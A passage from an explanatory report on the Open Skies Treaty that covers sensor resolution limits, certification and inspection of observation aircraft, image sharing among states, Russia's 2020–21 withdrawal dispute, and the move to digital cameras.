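The planners divided the route into legs, found the highest ground under the flight path on each leg, and added Hmin to its elevation. For a camera with an Hmin of 1,085 metres on a leg whose highest point is 400 metres above sea level, the lowest permitted altitude is 1,485 metres. The pictures are coarser where the ground is lower, so over a valley at sea level on that leg the same camera would resolve only about 41 centimetres. Ground beside the flight path could also be higher than the ground beneath it, and if the host thought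 the terrain would let a camera capture finer detail than the limit allowed, it could propose changes to the mission plan.

The planners then corrected for the weather. Cold air is denser than warm air, so an aircraft in cold air is lower than its altimeter indicates. The correction is the altitude multiplied by the difference from the standard temperature and divided by 288. If the air is 10 degrees colder than standard, the crew in the example has to fly at an indicated 1,537 metres instead of 1,485. Another correction is needed if air traffic controllers assign heights by "flight level", because every pilot then sets the altimeter to the same standard pressure. Each hectopascal of difference between the standard and real pressures shifts the reading by about eight metres. In a deep depression, with pressure 20 hectopascals below standard, an uncorrected aircraft would fly about 165 metres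 too low.

Controllers also keep aircraft at set altitudes, which rarely match the calculated one. The crew took the nearest permitted altitude, above or below, which for most low flights had to be within 150 metres of the calculated one. The treaty's resolution limit has a tolerance because of this rounding. Dunay and colleagues write that the parties agreed in practice to accept anything from 25 to 35 centimetres, but the text of the Open Skies Consultative Commission allows a deviation of five centimetres either way only as an exception, when the rounding rules make it necessary.

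Rounding hardly mattered for a high-flying aircraft, since a 250-metre change at a height of 11,000 metres alters the resolution by less than a centimetre. At low heights, rounding could use up the whole allowance. An aircraft with an Hmin of 900 metres that rounded down by 150 metres would record detail of exactly 25 centimetres, and one with a lower Hmin could not round down that far. At Fürstenfeldbruck, the Hungarian and Ukrainian crews also made test passes at 85 and 115 per cent of their expected minimum heights, where the resolutions would be about 25 and 35 centimetres if resolution is proportional to height.

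### Blurring a picture on purpose

A crew that needed to fly below Hmin, because of cloud or to suit another sensor, could fit a filter that blurred the image. The Pod Group's panoramic camera normally had a minimum height of at least 3,810 metres. With a filter it could work from 786 metres, but the strip it photographed narrowed from about 21 kilometres to 4.3 kilometres.

The obvious objection from the host's side was that the visitors might use a computer to remove the blur once they were home. If a filter blurs every part of a picture in the same way, and the analyst knows how, software can in principle reverse it. Dunay and colleagues tried this on a digitally blurred aerial image of an airliner. A simple method recovered all the detail from a noise-free image, but failed completely when they added one per cent of random noise, almost too little to see. A more sophisticated method recovered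 part of the detail, including the aircraft's four engines, which had been indistinguishable in the blurred version.

So a uniform blur was not a safe way to comply. The book concludes that a filter has to blur different parts of the picture differently, or add enough noise to defeat the software. Russia asked for the German filters, and its extensive laboratory tests confirmed that the blurring was irreversible.

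Pictures taken without a filter were less of a worry, because a well-focused camera puts almost all the light from each point on the ground within one picture element, leaving no blur for software to reverse. The German test image met this condition. A computer could enlarge it or increase its contrast, which might help an analyst, but this would not reveal any new objects.

### Heat and radar

The test target for an infrared line scanner is a row of warm and cold bars instead of painted ones, and temperature difference takes the place of contrast. The treaty left the details to the Commission, which in October 1994 adopted a method for calculating the scanners' minimum height. As Dunay and colleagues describe the standard, a scanner has a resolution of 50 centimetres if it can separate bars of that width when neighbouring bars differ by three degrees in the heat they give off. A hot engine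 differs from cold ground by far more than that, so it would stand out much more clearly than the test bars.

The scanner also achieves its best resolution, 50 centimetres, only directly beneath the aircraft. A line scanner sweeps from side to side, and its resolution worsens towards the edges, where the ground is further away and viewed at a slant. The type that Germany prepared for Open Skies covered a strip 1.15 times as wide as the aircraft's height above the ground, so 50 centimetres became about 66 at the edges.

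Synthetic aperture radar needed a different kind of test because its resolution does not depend on the aircraft's height, so it has no Hmin. The parties had to establish that the radar's resolution was no finer than three metres. In October and November 1992, Danish, Russian and Canadian aircraft flew three very different radars over specially designed targets in Hungary, and the Commission drew on the results when it settled the test method that December.

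The method for measuring radar resolution, Decision Number Seven in Tractatenblad, uses nine corner reflectors, set in a square of three rows of three, at least 100 metres apart. Each reflector has three metal surfaces at right angles, which send a radar pulse straight back to its source. Each one appears on the radar image as a bright spot, and a sharper radar produces a smaller spot. Analysts measure the width of each spot at about 71 per cent of its peak strength, both along the flight path and across it. They convert the widths to metres by comparing the known distances between reflectors with the distances on the image, then average the nine results in each direction.

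A second row of at least 12 reflectors, each stronger than the last, tests whether the radar records bright and faint signals in proportion. This matters because a radar that cannot fully record its strongest signals flattens the top of a bright spot, so the spot looks wider and the radar seems less sharp than it is.

The three-metre figure, like the 30-centimetre one, suggests a sharper image than it describes. Across the flight path, Decision Number Seven measures resolution along the slanting line from the aircraft to the target, although it calls the result "ground resolution". When the radar views flat ground at 45 degrees, three metres along that line covers about 4.2 metres on the ground.

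## How did the parties check one another's sensors?

The parties checked each other's equipment twice, because a minimum flight height protected the observed party only if the aircraft carried the same cameras, lenses and film that experts had used to calculate that height. Before a type of aircraft could make observation flights, experts from other states examined it and its sensors in a joint test called certification. At the start of each mission, the observed party inspected the aircraft that had arrived, and it kept its own monitors on board throughout the flight.

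### Certification

Every party could take part in certifying any other party's aircraft. Annex D, in the online copy headed *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, set this timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 60 days before | The owner announces the place, the seven-day period, the type of aircraft and its sensors |
| Within 10 days of the notice | Other states say whether they want to attend |
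| At least 30 days before | Those attending send the names and arrival details of their experts |
| At least 14 days before | The owner sends photographs, descriptions and operating instructions for each sensor |
| During the seven days | Ground examination, test flight, joint analysis and report |

Unless the parties agreed otherwise, no more than 40 experts could attend, with at most four from any one state.

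The owner had to give the visitors enough data to know what they should find. This included photographs of each sensor, removed from the aircraft and filling at least 80 per cent of the picture. Before the ground examination began, the owner also handed over the specifications of its film and developing machines, a curve showing how well each lens reproduced fine detail, and the results of its own resolution tests at different heights.

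The ground examination could last up to three eight-hour periods for each aircraft. The owner had to give access to the whole aircraft, supply power to run the sensors, and open compartments or remove panels where the experts needed to see a sensor. The experts could take measurements, make sketches and carry their notes home without showing them to the owner. They could not damage anything or leave the aircraft unfit to fly. Both sides listed every tool the experts took on board and checked the list afterwards, which made it harder for the experts to leave a device behind.

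For the test flight, visiting experts could inspect the calibration target, check that it met the specifications, watch the sensor operators and follow the film from the opening of the cassette through development. The owner and the visitors then analysed the images together and wrote a report. In it they recorded the minimum height for each camera and scanner and the resolution of any radar, and confirmed that the sensor covers worked as the treaty required.

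The aircraft counted as certified unless the participants failed to agree on the report. Nobody could then use the aircraft for observation flights until they resolved the disagreement, and Annex D set no deadline. A single delegation could therefore keep another state's aircraft out of use. States that had not taken part could not reject the report, so governments had a good reason to send someone. If nobody else asked to attend, the owner tested the aircraft and wrote the report alone.

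This veto protected states that expected foreign aircraft overhead, but a government could also use it to obstruct a rival. The rival could still have flown by borrowing a certified aircraft from a third state. A state had to give 90 days' notice and repeat certification to add or replace a sensor, so the veto also applied when states later changed from film to digital cameras.

### The trials of 1997 and 2001

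The signatories practised certification while they waited for the treaty to enter into force. Clear and Block describe a partial certification of an American aircraft at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio in August 1995 and show German and Russian observers examining its radar antenna. Dunay and colleagues say that a German trial in June 1997 was probably the first comprehensive certification to follow the treaty's rules strictly.

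Germany held it at Köln-Wahn airfield and presented a Tupolev 154 that had been the East German presidential aircraft. More people wanted to attend than the limit of 40 observers allowed, so the organisers chose 40 from 20 countries according to each country's flight quota. They sent out the technical documents four weeks ahead, in English and Russian. Each day they divided the observers between the aircraft, the film laboratory and the calibration target at Mendig, about 80 kilometres away.

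On two days the aircraft circled over the target for about five hours. The crew tested each combination of camera, film and filter. They used one film at high altitudes and another at low ones, and added blurring filters for some of the low passes. Technicians developed the film overnight with observers present. At Mendig, observers used a hand-held light meter to check that the target's contrast was suitable for the calculation. The maintenance team and the company that had converted the aircraft sent representatives to answer questions.

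All 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and altitude passed. Three months later the aircraft collided with an American transport plane over the South Atlantic, killing everyone on both.

A larger exercise followed at Fürstenfeldbruck in Bavaria from 30 July to 13 August 2001. Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom each brought an aircraft, and Canada's carried the Pod Group's cameras. Dunay and colleagues list these five, although elsewhere they put the total at six. Every combination the crews tested met expectations. However, the exercise revealed the discrepancy between the German and French targets and a need to clarify some of the parties' standards for processing film. Dunay and colleagues thought that some states' laboratories might not meet the strict requirements in the Commission's guidance.

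By then the Open Skies Consultative Commission had made certification more flexible, partly because Russia had become more accommodating after 1996. A state could submit minimum heights it had already measured, and the visiting experts only had to confirm them. This saved a lot of flying, and the experts still did not have to take the owner's word. If an owner claimed that a camera reached a resolution of 30 centimetres at 1,500 metres when it actually did so at 1,800, the test pictures from 1,500 metres would show bars only 25 centimetres wide.

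The real certifications took place between April and July 2002 in Germany, the United States, France and the United Kingdom. Aircraft and sensors from 16 states passed, including the ten states that shared the pod.

These results are good evidence that the cameras performed as their owners said and that experts from former enemy countries could agree on a measurement. They are weaker evidence that the experts would catch cheating, because in the accounts of the 1997 and 2001 trials, nobody hid a forbidden sensor to test them.

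### Inspection before take-off

A state with several aircraft of the same type, carrying identical sensors, needed to present only one for certification. The inspection before each mission therefore had to establish that the aircraft to be flown matched the one the experts had examined, down to the lenses and film. It also had to establish that nothing forbidden was on board.

The sensor covers could be removed only from outside the aircraft. If the aircraft landed in another member state on the way, officials there checked the covers on landing and again before departure. The observed party checked them on arrival and again before the aircraft left for home.

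Up to ten inspectors then had at most eight hours to examine the aircraft. They could use a borescope (a thin camera probe for looking into narrow spaces), X-ray and ultrasonic equipment for looking behind panels, infrared sensors, and an analyser for electronic circuits. The visitors had the right to examine these tools first. Clear and Block include a photograph of Ukrainian officials doing so in April 1997, before American inspectors examined a Ukrainian aircraft. If the inspectors could not account for all their equipment afterwards, the visitors could cancel the flight without it counting against their quota.

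If the inspectors found something wrong, the visitors had to show that the aircraft complied. If they could not, the observed party could forbid the flight. It had to state its reasons immediately and, under Article VIII (in the FAS copy of the treaty), send every other party a written explanation within seven days.

When the observed party doubted a sensor's performance, it could request a demonstration flight of up to two hours. It supplied the target and developed the film near the airfield while the visitors watched. If a camera was too sharp at its certified minimum height, the observed party could propose a higher minimum. Flying higher would not fix a radar that was too sharp, so the observed party could forbid its use. It could also forbid the whole flight, but then it had to take the matter to the Commission.

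Either side could also ask for a pass over the target during the observation flight itself, so that the mission's film would show how sharp the camera was that day.

### Monitors during the flight

The observed party's monitors could move around the aircraft, including the flight deck, as long as they did not endanger the flight or get in the crew's way. They could listen to radio traffic, watch the sensors operating and record the aircraft's altitude. The chief monitor could also question the crew and speak to air traffic controllers. The United States chose monitors who could follow what was happening. Clear and Block say its deputy team chiefs were experienced pilots or navigators, and its sensor operators also spoke Russian.

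If an aircraft weighed no more than 35,000 kilograms at take-off and was to fly no more than 1,500 kilometres, the visitors had to accept only two monitors and an interpreter on board, however many sensor stations it had.

The monitors mattered most when the weather forced a change of plan. A crew that met cloud could fly lower than the flight plan specified, but the observed party could then forbid the use of any sensor whose minimum height was above the new altitude. For example, an aircraft might carry a film camera with a minimum height of 1,500 metres and a video camera with a minimum of 1,000 metres. If it came down to 1,200 metres, the observed party could forbid the film camera but not the video camera. If the aircraft had to go more than 50 kilometres off its route, the observed party could forbid the use of all sensors beyond that distance.

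The monitors had no right to take control of the aircraft or its sensors. If a crew ignored them, they could record and report the breach. The crew also had to label the images with the aircraft's height and position, so the parties would have more than memory to rely on in a dispute after landing.

### Challenging a certified sensor

If a party had used or hosted an aircraft several times and believed that one of the aircraft's cameras no longer matched the certified version, it would notify every other party under Article IV. The state that had designated the aircraft then had to make sure the camera matched, by repairing, adjusting or replacing it if necessary. The party that raised the concern could also ask for a demonstration flight the next time anyone used the aircraft, and other states with the same concern could send people to take part.

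If doubts remained, any of them could refer the matter to the Commission. Article IV did not require the owner to ground the aircraft in the meantime, and because the Commission decided by consensus, the owner could block a ruling against itself. A challenge after certification was therefore weaker than an objection during it, when disagreement alone kept the aircraft out of use. But an observed party could still inspect the aircraft before each flight and refuse it if the sensors did not match, without waiting for the Commission.

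### Who supplied the aircraft

In most cases the observing party brought its own aircraft and sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). This protected it from having to use poor or badly maintained cameras. The observed party relied on inspection to guard against hidden cameras.

When the observed party supplied the aircraft, known as the taxi option, the risk was instead that the observing party would get poor images. The observing party could send up to five inspectors to examine the sensors and ask for a demonstration flight. If a sensor was inadequate, the observing party could accept a substitute, wait for a repair or leave without the flight counting against its quota. During the flight, its team could direct the sensor operators or, with advance notice, operate the sensors themselves. On a 1996 flight over Scotland in a British aircraft, a member of the American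 team watched the operator change the film and initialled a record of it.

The taxi option was expensive because the state that used it had to pay to operate the aircraft. From 2006, that state also had to provide an aircraft that could cover half the flight distance without refuelling. For a 6,500-kilometre flight over Russia, that meant 3,250 kilometres, but Russia's Antonov 30s could fly only about 2,650 kilometres even at 6,000 metres, and less at lower altitudes.

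Russia had already begun to relax its position. In July 2002 it announced that, unless it gave notice otherwise, visitors starting from Ulan-Ude in Siberia would have to bring their own aircraft or borrow one. It also let France, the United Kingdom and the United States use non-Russian aircraft on one flight each from near Moscow in 2002 and 2003. Dunay and colleagues attribute the Ulan-Ude decision to financial, logistical and technical reasons, so it is weak evidence that Russia had come to trust foreign aircraft.

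A state without a suitable aircraft could hire one from another treaty member that was not being observed. The hiring state's observers and the observed party's monitors would then both be on board. This mainly helped governments that made too few flights to justify buying an aircraft. The United States spent about $62 million on three aircraft conversions and related equipment, whereas Spain received only one flight in the first distribution of quotas. For many years, even Germany chose not to replace the aircraft it lost in 1997.

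Spain also belonged to the Pod Group, along with Belgium, Canada, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal. The group's pod fitted C-130 transports that air forces already used for other work. The Commission agreed that certifying the pod on one C-130 would cover all the members' aircraft. To reassure the other parties, the group had to do extra tests beforehand and provide information about its other aircraft.

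The pod saved money but was awkward to use. The ten states had to schedule their flights around one another, and after each mission technicians took the pod off the aircraft and returned it to Brussels. The crew could not reload film in flight, or detect or fix a camera failure. They sometimes had to change film in the open on an airfield.

### What the checks could detect

The checks were strongest against using a declared camera to take pictures that were too sharp, which was the breach the resolution limits were meant to prevent. To do this, a crew would have had to fit a different lens or film, or fly too low. Inspectors could find the wrong equipment before take-off, and monitors could watch the altitude. The observed party also received a copy of the film, which its analysts could check for detail finer than the treaty allowed, but by then the observing party would have the pictures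 too.

Small breaches were harder to prove, since two valid targets could give minimum heights that differed by 20 per cent. This mattered little in practice, because resolution a few centimetres finer than allowed would not have revealed the small fittings that the limit was meant to hide.

Hidden equipment was the more serious problem. An extra camera would have needed an opening or window in the aircraft's skin, which gave inspectors an obvious place to look. A device for intercepting radio signals would probably have been much harder to find, because every aircraft carries radios, navigation receivers and computers, and the treaty allowed any equipment the crew needed to fly. With eight hours and an X-ray machine, inspectors could find an undeclared box behind a panel, but they might not have been able to tell whether an ordinary-looking radio also recorded military transmissions.

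Russia seems to have doubted that inspection was enough. It had the right to examine every foreign aircraft with all these tools, yet in the treaty's early years it insisted on supplying the aircraft for most flights over its territory.

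## Who received the images, and what did sharing achieve?

Inspectors and monitors controlled what an aircraft could record. Article IX of the treaty, in the FAS copy, covered who kept the original recordings, who could have copies, and what the recordings could be used for.

Both sides watched the crew seal the film after the flight. The officials who attended its development watched the technicians break the seal and then followed every step of storage and copying, so neither side could open the film alone before copies existed.

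A laboratory could still ruin a film, by accident or on purpose, so the state developing it added a graded test strip to each roll, like the one used to calibrate cameras. Both sides then compared the developed strip with the values expected for that type of film. If the strip looked right but the landscape was too dark, the laboratory was probably not to blame. According to FAS's summary of the Consultative Commission's decisions, the observing party took responsibility if the film was poor and the two sides could not find out why.

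When there was only one negative, the observing party kept it, and the observed party received a copy made directly from it on film of the same size. If a crew had to cut a flight short and the flight did not count against both sides' quotas, the observing party could not keep the data.

### Choosing between two originals

The treaty also allowed aircraft to carry duplicate cameras, or recorders that made two original tapes. The duplicate cameras, their film and its processing had to be identical. The side that had not supplied the aircraft chose first between the two originals. If the Americans flew their own aircraft over Russia, the Russians picked one of the two negatives and the Americans kept the other.

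The treaty gives no reason for this rule, but it resembles letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. If the Americans had secretly fitted a sharper lens to one of the two cameras, they could not have known which negative the Russians would take, so the Russians would have had an even chance of getting the proof. With sharper lenses on both cameras, the Russians would have been certain to get it.

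The rule gave less protection to visitors who flew in the host's aircraft. A host had little use for photographs of its own territory, so it would have lost little by spoiling both negatives. These visitors had to rely on passes over the test target and on watching the technicians develop the film.

For radar, the side that had not supplied the aircraft could choose to receive either a finished image or the raw signals used to make it. With the raw signals, its specialists could produce the image themselves instead of trusting the other side's software.

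### What the observed state learned

Any other party could ask the observing party for copies of the images. Within seven days of leaving the observed country, the observing party sent every party a mission report with the route, the weather, when each sensor had operated and roughly how much it had recorded. Governments could use these reports to choose which images to request. A request had to name the flight, the sensor and the part of the flight. Spitzer describes the price of copies as nominal. The requesting party had to notify the observed party, which could not veto the request.

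The observed party therefore knew what pictures existed and which other members had asked for them. After an American flight, a Russian officer could examine the same film and see whether the doors of a particular hangar had been open. The officer didn't have to guess what the aircraft had photographed, which removed one reason to assume the worst, but could not know what American analysts had concluded from the pictures or which satellite images they had compared them with. The officer could also see which camouflage had worked, as the American delegation had feared in 1990.

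### What states with few flights gained

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe writes in *Open Skies Consultative Commission* that the treaty was meant to let all participants, "regardless of size", obtain information. Shared images mattered because flights were scarce. In the first distribution of quotas, Spain had one flight and Portugal, Iceland and Georgia had none, but any of them could order images from another country's flight over Russia. Former US Secretary of State George Shultz, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that for most members the treaty was the "only means" of getting timely overhead images to ease their security concerns.

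Small states could also join a flight, because the observing party could include other members' officials on its team. Spitzer reports that two or three states often shared a mission to save money.

Russia expected to gain from sharing too. Dunay and colleagues quote a note prepared for the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, before it ratified the treaty in 2001. According to the note, Russia's own flights and the images it would get from other members would together add an estimated 6 to 7 per cent to its total volume of information, in a range of detail that its satellites largely missed.

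Sharing probably helped Russia less than the Duma hoped. NATO members agreed not to fly over one another, so most of the available pictures of NATO countries came from flights Russia had made itself. NATO members had many more pictures of Russia to share with each other. In the first distribution, the United States had eight of the 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, but it could also order copies from the other 20. A state's quota of flights over Russia therefore did not limit how many pictures of Russia it could collect.

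The Russian Foreign Ministry complained that a state flying over Russia could pass what it learned to its allies. *Open Skies Clouded by Sham and Ambiguity*, a commentary from the Russian side published by the London defence institute RUSI, argued that sharing shifted the balance of information against Russia. It said that Russia had accepted over 500 flights, about a third of the treaty's total.

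### One picture for both sides

An Open Skies photograph was much harder to dismiss as a fake than a satellite photograph released by one government. The accused state's own officials had inspected the camera, flown on the aircraft, watched the laboratory process the film and taken a copy home. Spitzer writes that the images have "a high degree of undisputed authenticity". With a satellite photograph, other states have to trust that the government releasing it has not altered the picture or mistaken the place or date.

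Sharing the images settled what the camera had recorded, but governments could still disagree about what the images meant. For example, two governments might agree that a photograph showed sixty trucks at a railhead but disagree about whether the trucks were leaving for an exercise or an invasion.

There are some examples of Open Skies flights during crises, but less evidence of their effect. In June 1999, while the United States was assembling its task force for Kosovo, Russia made a trial flight over American bases in Germany. Dunay and colleagues think this flight, together with Russian ground inspections under other agreements, demonstrated the treaty's value in a crisis. The flight showed that Russia could look for itself at a tense moment, but Dunay and colleagues do not say whether the pictures changed any Russian judgement. In 2014 Ukraine invited flights over its territory, and the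 Congressional Research Service says they helped to monitor activity along the Russian border. The flights did not settle Russia and Ukraine's argument about what was happening there.

### How much did states use the copies?

There seems to be no published count of the copies governments requested, so it is hard to say how much the right to obtain copies mattered in practice. Early evidence suggests that sharing was limited. During the trial flights of the 1990s, only the states involved in a flight shared its images. Dunay and colleagues wrote in 2004 that states kept their imagery in classified national systems and "scarcely" made data or results available to each other. A French Senate paper from 1992–93 had expected a common Open Skies data bank, which would have made the images easier to find and compare.

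Small states also needed to be able to interpret the images they received. An analyst with a magnifier could study a photograph, but radar and digital images required equipment and expertise that many members lacked. Article IX gave them no right to see another state's analysis. Dunay and colleagues suggested that willing states set up joint analysis centres, separate from their intelligence services, so that they could share conclusions as well as images.

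The treaty's images were not classified, but only government agencies could have them. Even the OSCE, to which all the treaty's members belonged, could not receive images without the consent of the states photographed.

Governments shared images much more freely when they used the same aircraft outside the treaty's rules. During the Oder flood of 1997, a German crew photographed the river from the mouth of the Neisse to the Baltic twice in ten days. Technicians developed the film overnight, and the Polish regional government and the German state of Brandenburg had the pictures the next day. After Hurricane Mitch in 1998, the United States gave its aerial photographs of Central America to the governments concerned and to a large relief organisation. Pictures of flooded villages rarely reveal military secrets, so these cases do not show that states would have shared pictures of an air base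 as freely.

### A rule on use that nobody could check

The resolution limit capped what anyone could learn from a picture but did not control who had it. For that, the treaty relied on Article IX, which required members to use the data "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty".

Counting tanks to check a declared total clearly fits the aims in the treaty's preamble, and choosing targets for an attack clearly does not. But an intelligence agency that added a photograph to its general file on the Russian army could say it was using the openness the treaty was meant to create.

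Commission Decision 9/02 gave the rule slightly more force. The arms control researcher Alexander Graef reports in *The Skies are Closing In* that it classed the data as "sensitive information" and obliged members to take appropriate measures to protect it. He also notes that the treaty does not expressly forbid passing data to non-members. The best argument that the treaty forbids this implicitly is that Article IX makes the data available to "States Parties" and gives nobody else a right to it. But a member that showed a non-member a photograph to calm a crisis could argue that it was serving the treaty's purposes.

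Even a clear prohibition on passing images to other governments would have been difficult to enforce, because monitors followed the film only as far as the laboratory. The observed party could tell from its own copy of the film if a crew had used too sharp a camera, but not if an official had later passed on a duplicate.

### Russia's demand for guarantees

While the United States belonged to the treaty, it had a right to the images its allies took of Russia. It lost that right when it left in November 2020, but most of the remaining members were its NATO allies. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, and it feared that these allies would keep sharing their images of Russia with Washington.

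Russian diplomats raised the problem before the American withdrawal took effect. In July 2020 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia would need "solid guarantees" from America's allies. At the treaty's review conference that October, he argued that the allies would face "a conflict of obligations" between the alliance and the treaty, as Reif and Bugos (2020) report in *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues*. He said that Article IX should come first, and proposed that members confirm this by exchanging diplomatic notes. He said he was disappointed by their reaction.

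According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, demanded two written legal commitments from the remaining members on 12 November. They were to promise not to send data on flights over Russia to the United States, and not to close any of their territory to Russian flights because it contained American bases. Poland had allegedly already refused one leg of a Russian flight over the American missile defence base at Redzikowo, although Russia flew it later.

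Russia then submitted a draft to the Commission that would amend decision 9/02 to explicitly prohibit transfers to third parties. (Graef dates the draft to November in one account and to 11 December in the other.) This route was practical because, as with the sensor rules, the Commission could change some of the sharing rules without a new round of ratification. Many members doubted the change was needed, but they agreed to discuss it at the next regular meeting, on 25 January 2021.

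On 17 December President Vladimir Putin told his annual news conference that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and "make everything available to our US partners". Five days later the Foreign Ministry sent the other members a note asking them to accept the draft in legally binding form before 1 January. If they did not, Russia would begin to withdraw.

The foreign ministers of 16 states, including Germany and France, replied jointly on 30 December. They expressed "surprise" and refused the conditions, but offered an extraordinary session of the Commission or a return to the discussions planned for January. Some other members sent similar replies and some did not answer, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021). On 15 January Russia announced that it was starting its withdrawal procedure. Leonid Slutsky, who chaired the Duma's foreign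 affairs committee, cited the missing guarantees and the American departure as reasons, according to Interfax's *Treaty on Open Skies could threaten Russia's national security with U.S. withdrawal*.

### Would guarantees have helped?

The other members said that the treaty already contained both commitments. This was largely true of access to territory, which the treaty explicitly guarantees. Their case was weaker on data, because the treaty did not explicitly include the prohibition they said they were observing. For this reason, Graef calls the Russian concerns "not completely unfounded".

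The Carnegie Endowment article is more sceptical of Russia's motives. It argues that the campaign was less about security than about Russia's wish for equal status with the United States, and that allied photographs would have added little to what American satellites already showed. It also argues that written assurances would have done nothing to stop illegal sharing. Russia would have been no better able to detect a leak after the Europeans signed than before. It is also unclear whether a ban on sharing sensor data would have covered an ally's written assessment of the images.

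But if the guarantees would have changed so little, the refusal is harder to defend, because the Europeans could have given them without losing much, perhaps in the Commission and without accepting a ten-day deadline. The Carnegie article faults them for not taking Russia's concerns seriously and for waiting, perhaps in the hope that Joe Biden would bring the United States back into the treaty, which would have entitled it to the images.

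## What happened when digital cameras and better satellites arrived?

At the time of the treaty's first review conference in 2005, members' crews were still using black and white film in cameras with 1960s technology. Scott Simmons, who chaired the members' working group on sensors, reports this in OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010) and adds that the group had not functioned for more than seven years. Commercial aerial photography was going digital, and by 2010 Kodak had stopped supplying two of its three Open Skies films. OSCE's *Final Document of the Second Review Conference* (2010) warned members that film would soon be scarce and expensive, and urged them to start budgeting for digital cameras.

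### How a digital camera became a video camera

The treaty had no category for digital still cameras, but its term "video cameras" was loose enough to cover them, as Western negotiators had hoped in 1992. In May 2010 the Open Skies Consultative Commission revised Decision Fourteen, its rule on video cameras, to allow commercially available digital aerial cameras. The change needed no ratification because it updated a sensor rather than amending the treaty.

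Articles IV and IX, in the Government of Canada's text, allowed only four optical cameras on an aircraft and required them to use black and white film. Video cameras were subject to the 30-centimetre limit but not to these two restrictions. Under those articles, a digital system classed as video could therefore have any number of lenses and record in colour.

The group began work on digital cameras in 2006. In early 2008 it invited seven manufacturers to show their products, and that April its American chair circulated a draft decision. Every member except Russia accepted it, according to a leaked cable from the American mission to the OSCE. Russia withheld its consent in May and sent comments in July. The Commission did not adopt a text for another two years.

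A dispute over Cyprus, unrelated to cameras, then caused a further delay. Spitzer (2011) explains in *Open Skies in Turbulence* that from January 2011 Turkey refused to approve any Commission agenda that listed Cyprus's application to join the treaty, and Greece refused to approve one that did not. The Commission allocated the next year's flights that October, but the dispute threatened the decisions needed to certify sensors on Russia's new aircraft. The impasse continued until July 2012.

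### Why the technical work was slow

The experts worried mainly that a government could sharpen a digital picture after the flight. Orych (2015), in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty*, writes that nobody can improve the resolution of a film negative once a laboratory has developed it. That is slightly too strong, because a government could scan a negative and process the scan. But digital cameras made such processing much easier, and some had it built in.

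One popular design, the line scanner, builds up a picture from rows of light detectors as the aircraft moves forward. Some models have two rows offset by half a pixel, and software combines them into an image with almost twice the resolution. Such a camera could pass a test at 30 centimetres in its ordinary mode and then produce pictures close to 15 centimetres from the same height. The experts found no physical way to disable the sharper mode in the models they examined, so they excluded those cameras. They later banned all visible-light line scanners, because even an ordinary one needs heavy processing to give the picture the right shape, and inspectors would have struggled to check that processing.

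Cameras that take a whole frame at once raised smaller problems. Some use several lenses and join the pictures where they overlap, so the experts had to check whether the joins were sharper than the rest. Polish specialists collected more than 2,000 calculations of minimum height from the readings of almost 110 observers, and found no difference. Other cameras place a tiny red, green or blue filter over each detector, and software fills in the missing colours. American specialists tried different ways of filling them in and found that the choice hardly affected resolution.

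The group also had to define the colours. A red, green or blue band had to be at least four times as wide as the distance between its centre and an agreed wavelength:

Δλ ≥ 4 × |λ(band) − λ(nominal)|

The agreed wavelength for green was 0.547 micrometres. A green band centred on 0.557, which is 0.010 away, had to be at least 0.040 micrometres wide. The rule excluded narrow bands tuned well away from the agreed colours. Near-infrared cameras could record from 0.690 to 1.100 micrometres, although the treaty's earlier video rules had excluded near-infrared light.

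Experts still judged sharpness by reading the bars on a painted target, but they now viewed its image on a screen instead of a negative. The Polish tests therefore also covered monitors, graphics cards and viewing software, any of which might affect what an observer could see.

### Certifying the camera and deleting the raw data

Spitzer lists five steps for certifying a digital camera. The basic idea was the same as for film, but the parties now had two chances to settle problems before the formal test.

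| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Test flights | The owner finds the heights at which each arrangement of cameras reaches the treaty's resolution |
| 2. Documents | The owner sends the other parties details of the sensors, the processing software and the test results |
| 3. Precertification | The owner demonstrates the certification procedures to the other parties |
| 4. Intermediate meeting | The parties deal with any remaining questions |
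| 5. Certification | Visiting experts confirm the flight heights |

The parties also agreed how to handle the data after each mission. Both sides watched the crew seal the storage devices for the journey to a processing station. There, technicians turned the raw data into finished images in a common file format, copied the images and checked the copies. They then erased the raw data and checked that the erasure had worked. Specialists from both sides attended throughout, and every party had documentation of the software. The two sides could keep only the finished files, which also recorded details of the flight.

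Deleting the raw data was the digital counterpart of watching the film laboratory. A government that had only the finished image would find it harder to extract extra detail later. Inspectors could confirm that a disk was empty, but they could not prove that no other copy existed, so they had to rely on having watched every device since the flight.

Simmons promised that the new system would be "faster, better, cheaper". Storage did fall to less than a thousandth of its earlier cost, but digital systems were not always faster. A laboratory could usually develop film overnight, whereas the digital system the United States later ordered would need several days to join the pictures from its many cameras.

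### The dispute over Russia's camera

Russia had delayed the digital rules, but it was the first to present a camera under them. In September 2013, 58 experts from 22 parties examined the OSDCAM 4060, which a small Moscow company called KSI had built from lenses and sensor chips sold for consumer cameras. Its 40 lenses were arranged in groups for use at different heights. One group covered a strip nearly three kilometres wide from about 1,100 metres. Others were used at about 3,400 metres and at about 6,600 metres, where the strip was about 12 kilometres wide. A separate group recorded near-infrared light from about 1,400 metres.

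Orych calls the certification "slightly problematic" but ultimately a success. The United States still took another eight months to sign. Spitzer says some American agencies suspected the camera could gather more information than the rules intended, while other officials argued that a 30-centimetre resolution on a digital camera was equivalent to the same resolution on film. The second group won, and TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reported the American approval on 2 June 2014. The camera made its first treaty flight in July, over Poland.

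The argument resumed when Russia prepared to use the camera over the United States. On 22 February 2016 it submitted technical data for a Tupolev 154 carrying the camera. Two days later Admiral Cecil Haney, head of US Strategic Command, told a congressional subcommittee that he was concerned about "any ability of another nation to learn more about our overall critical infrastructure". The Stimson Center repeats a stronger remark, which the New York Times had attributed to Haney, that the vulnerabilities and the cost of reducing them were "increasingly difficult to characterize". Inside Defense, however, described him as "unflappable" at the hearing.

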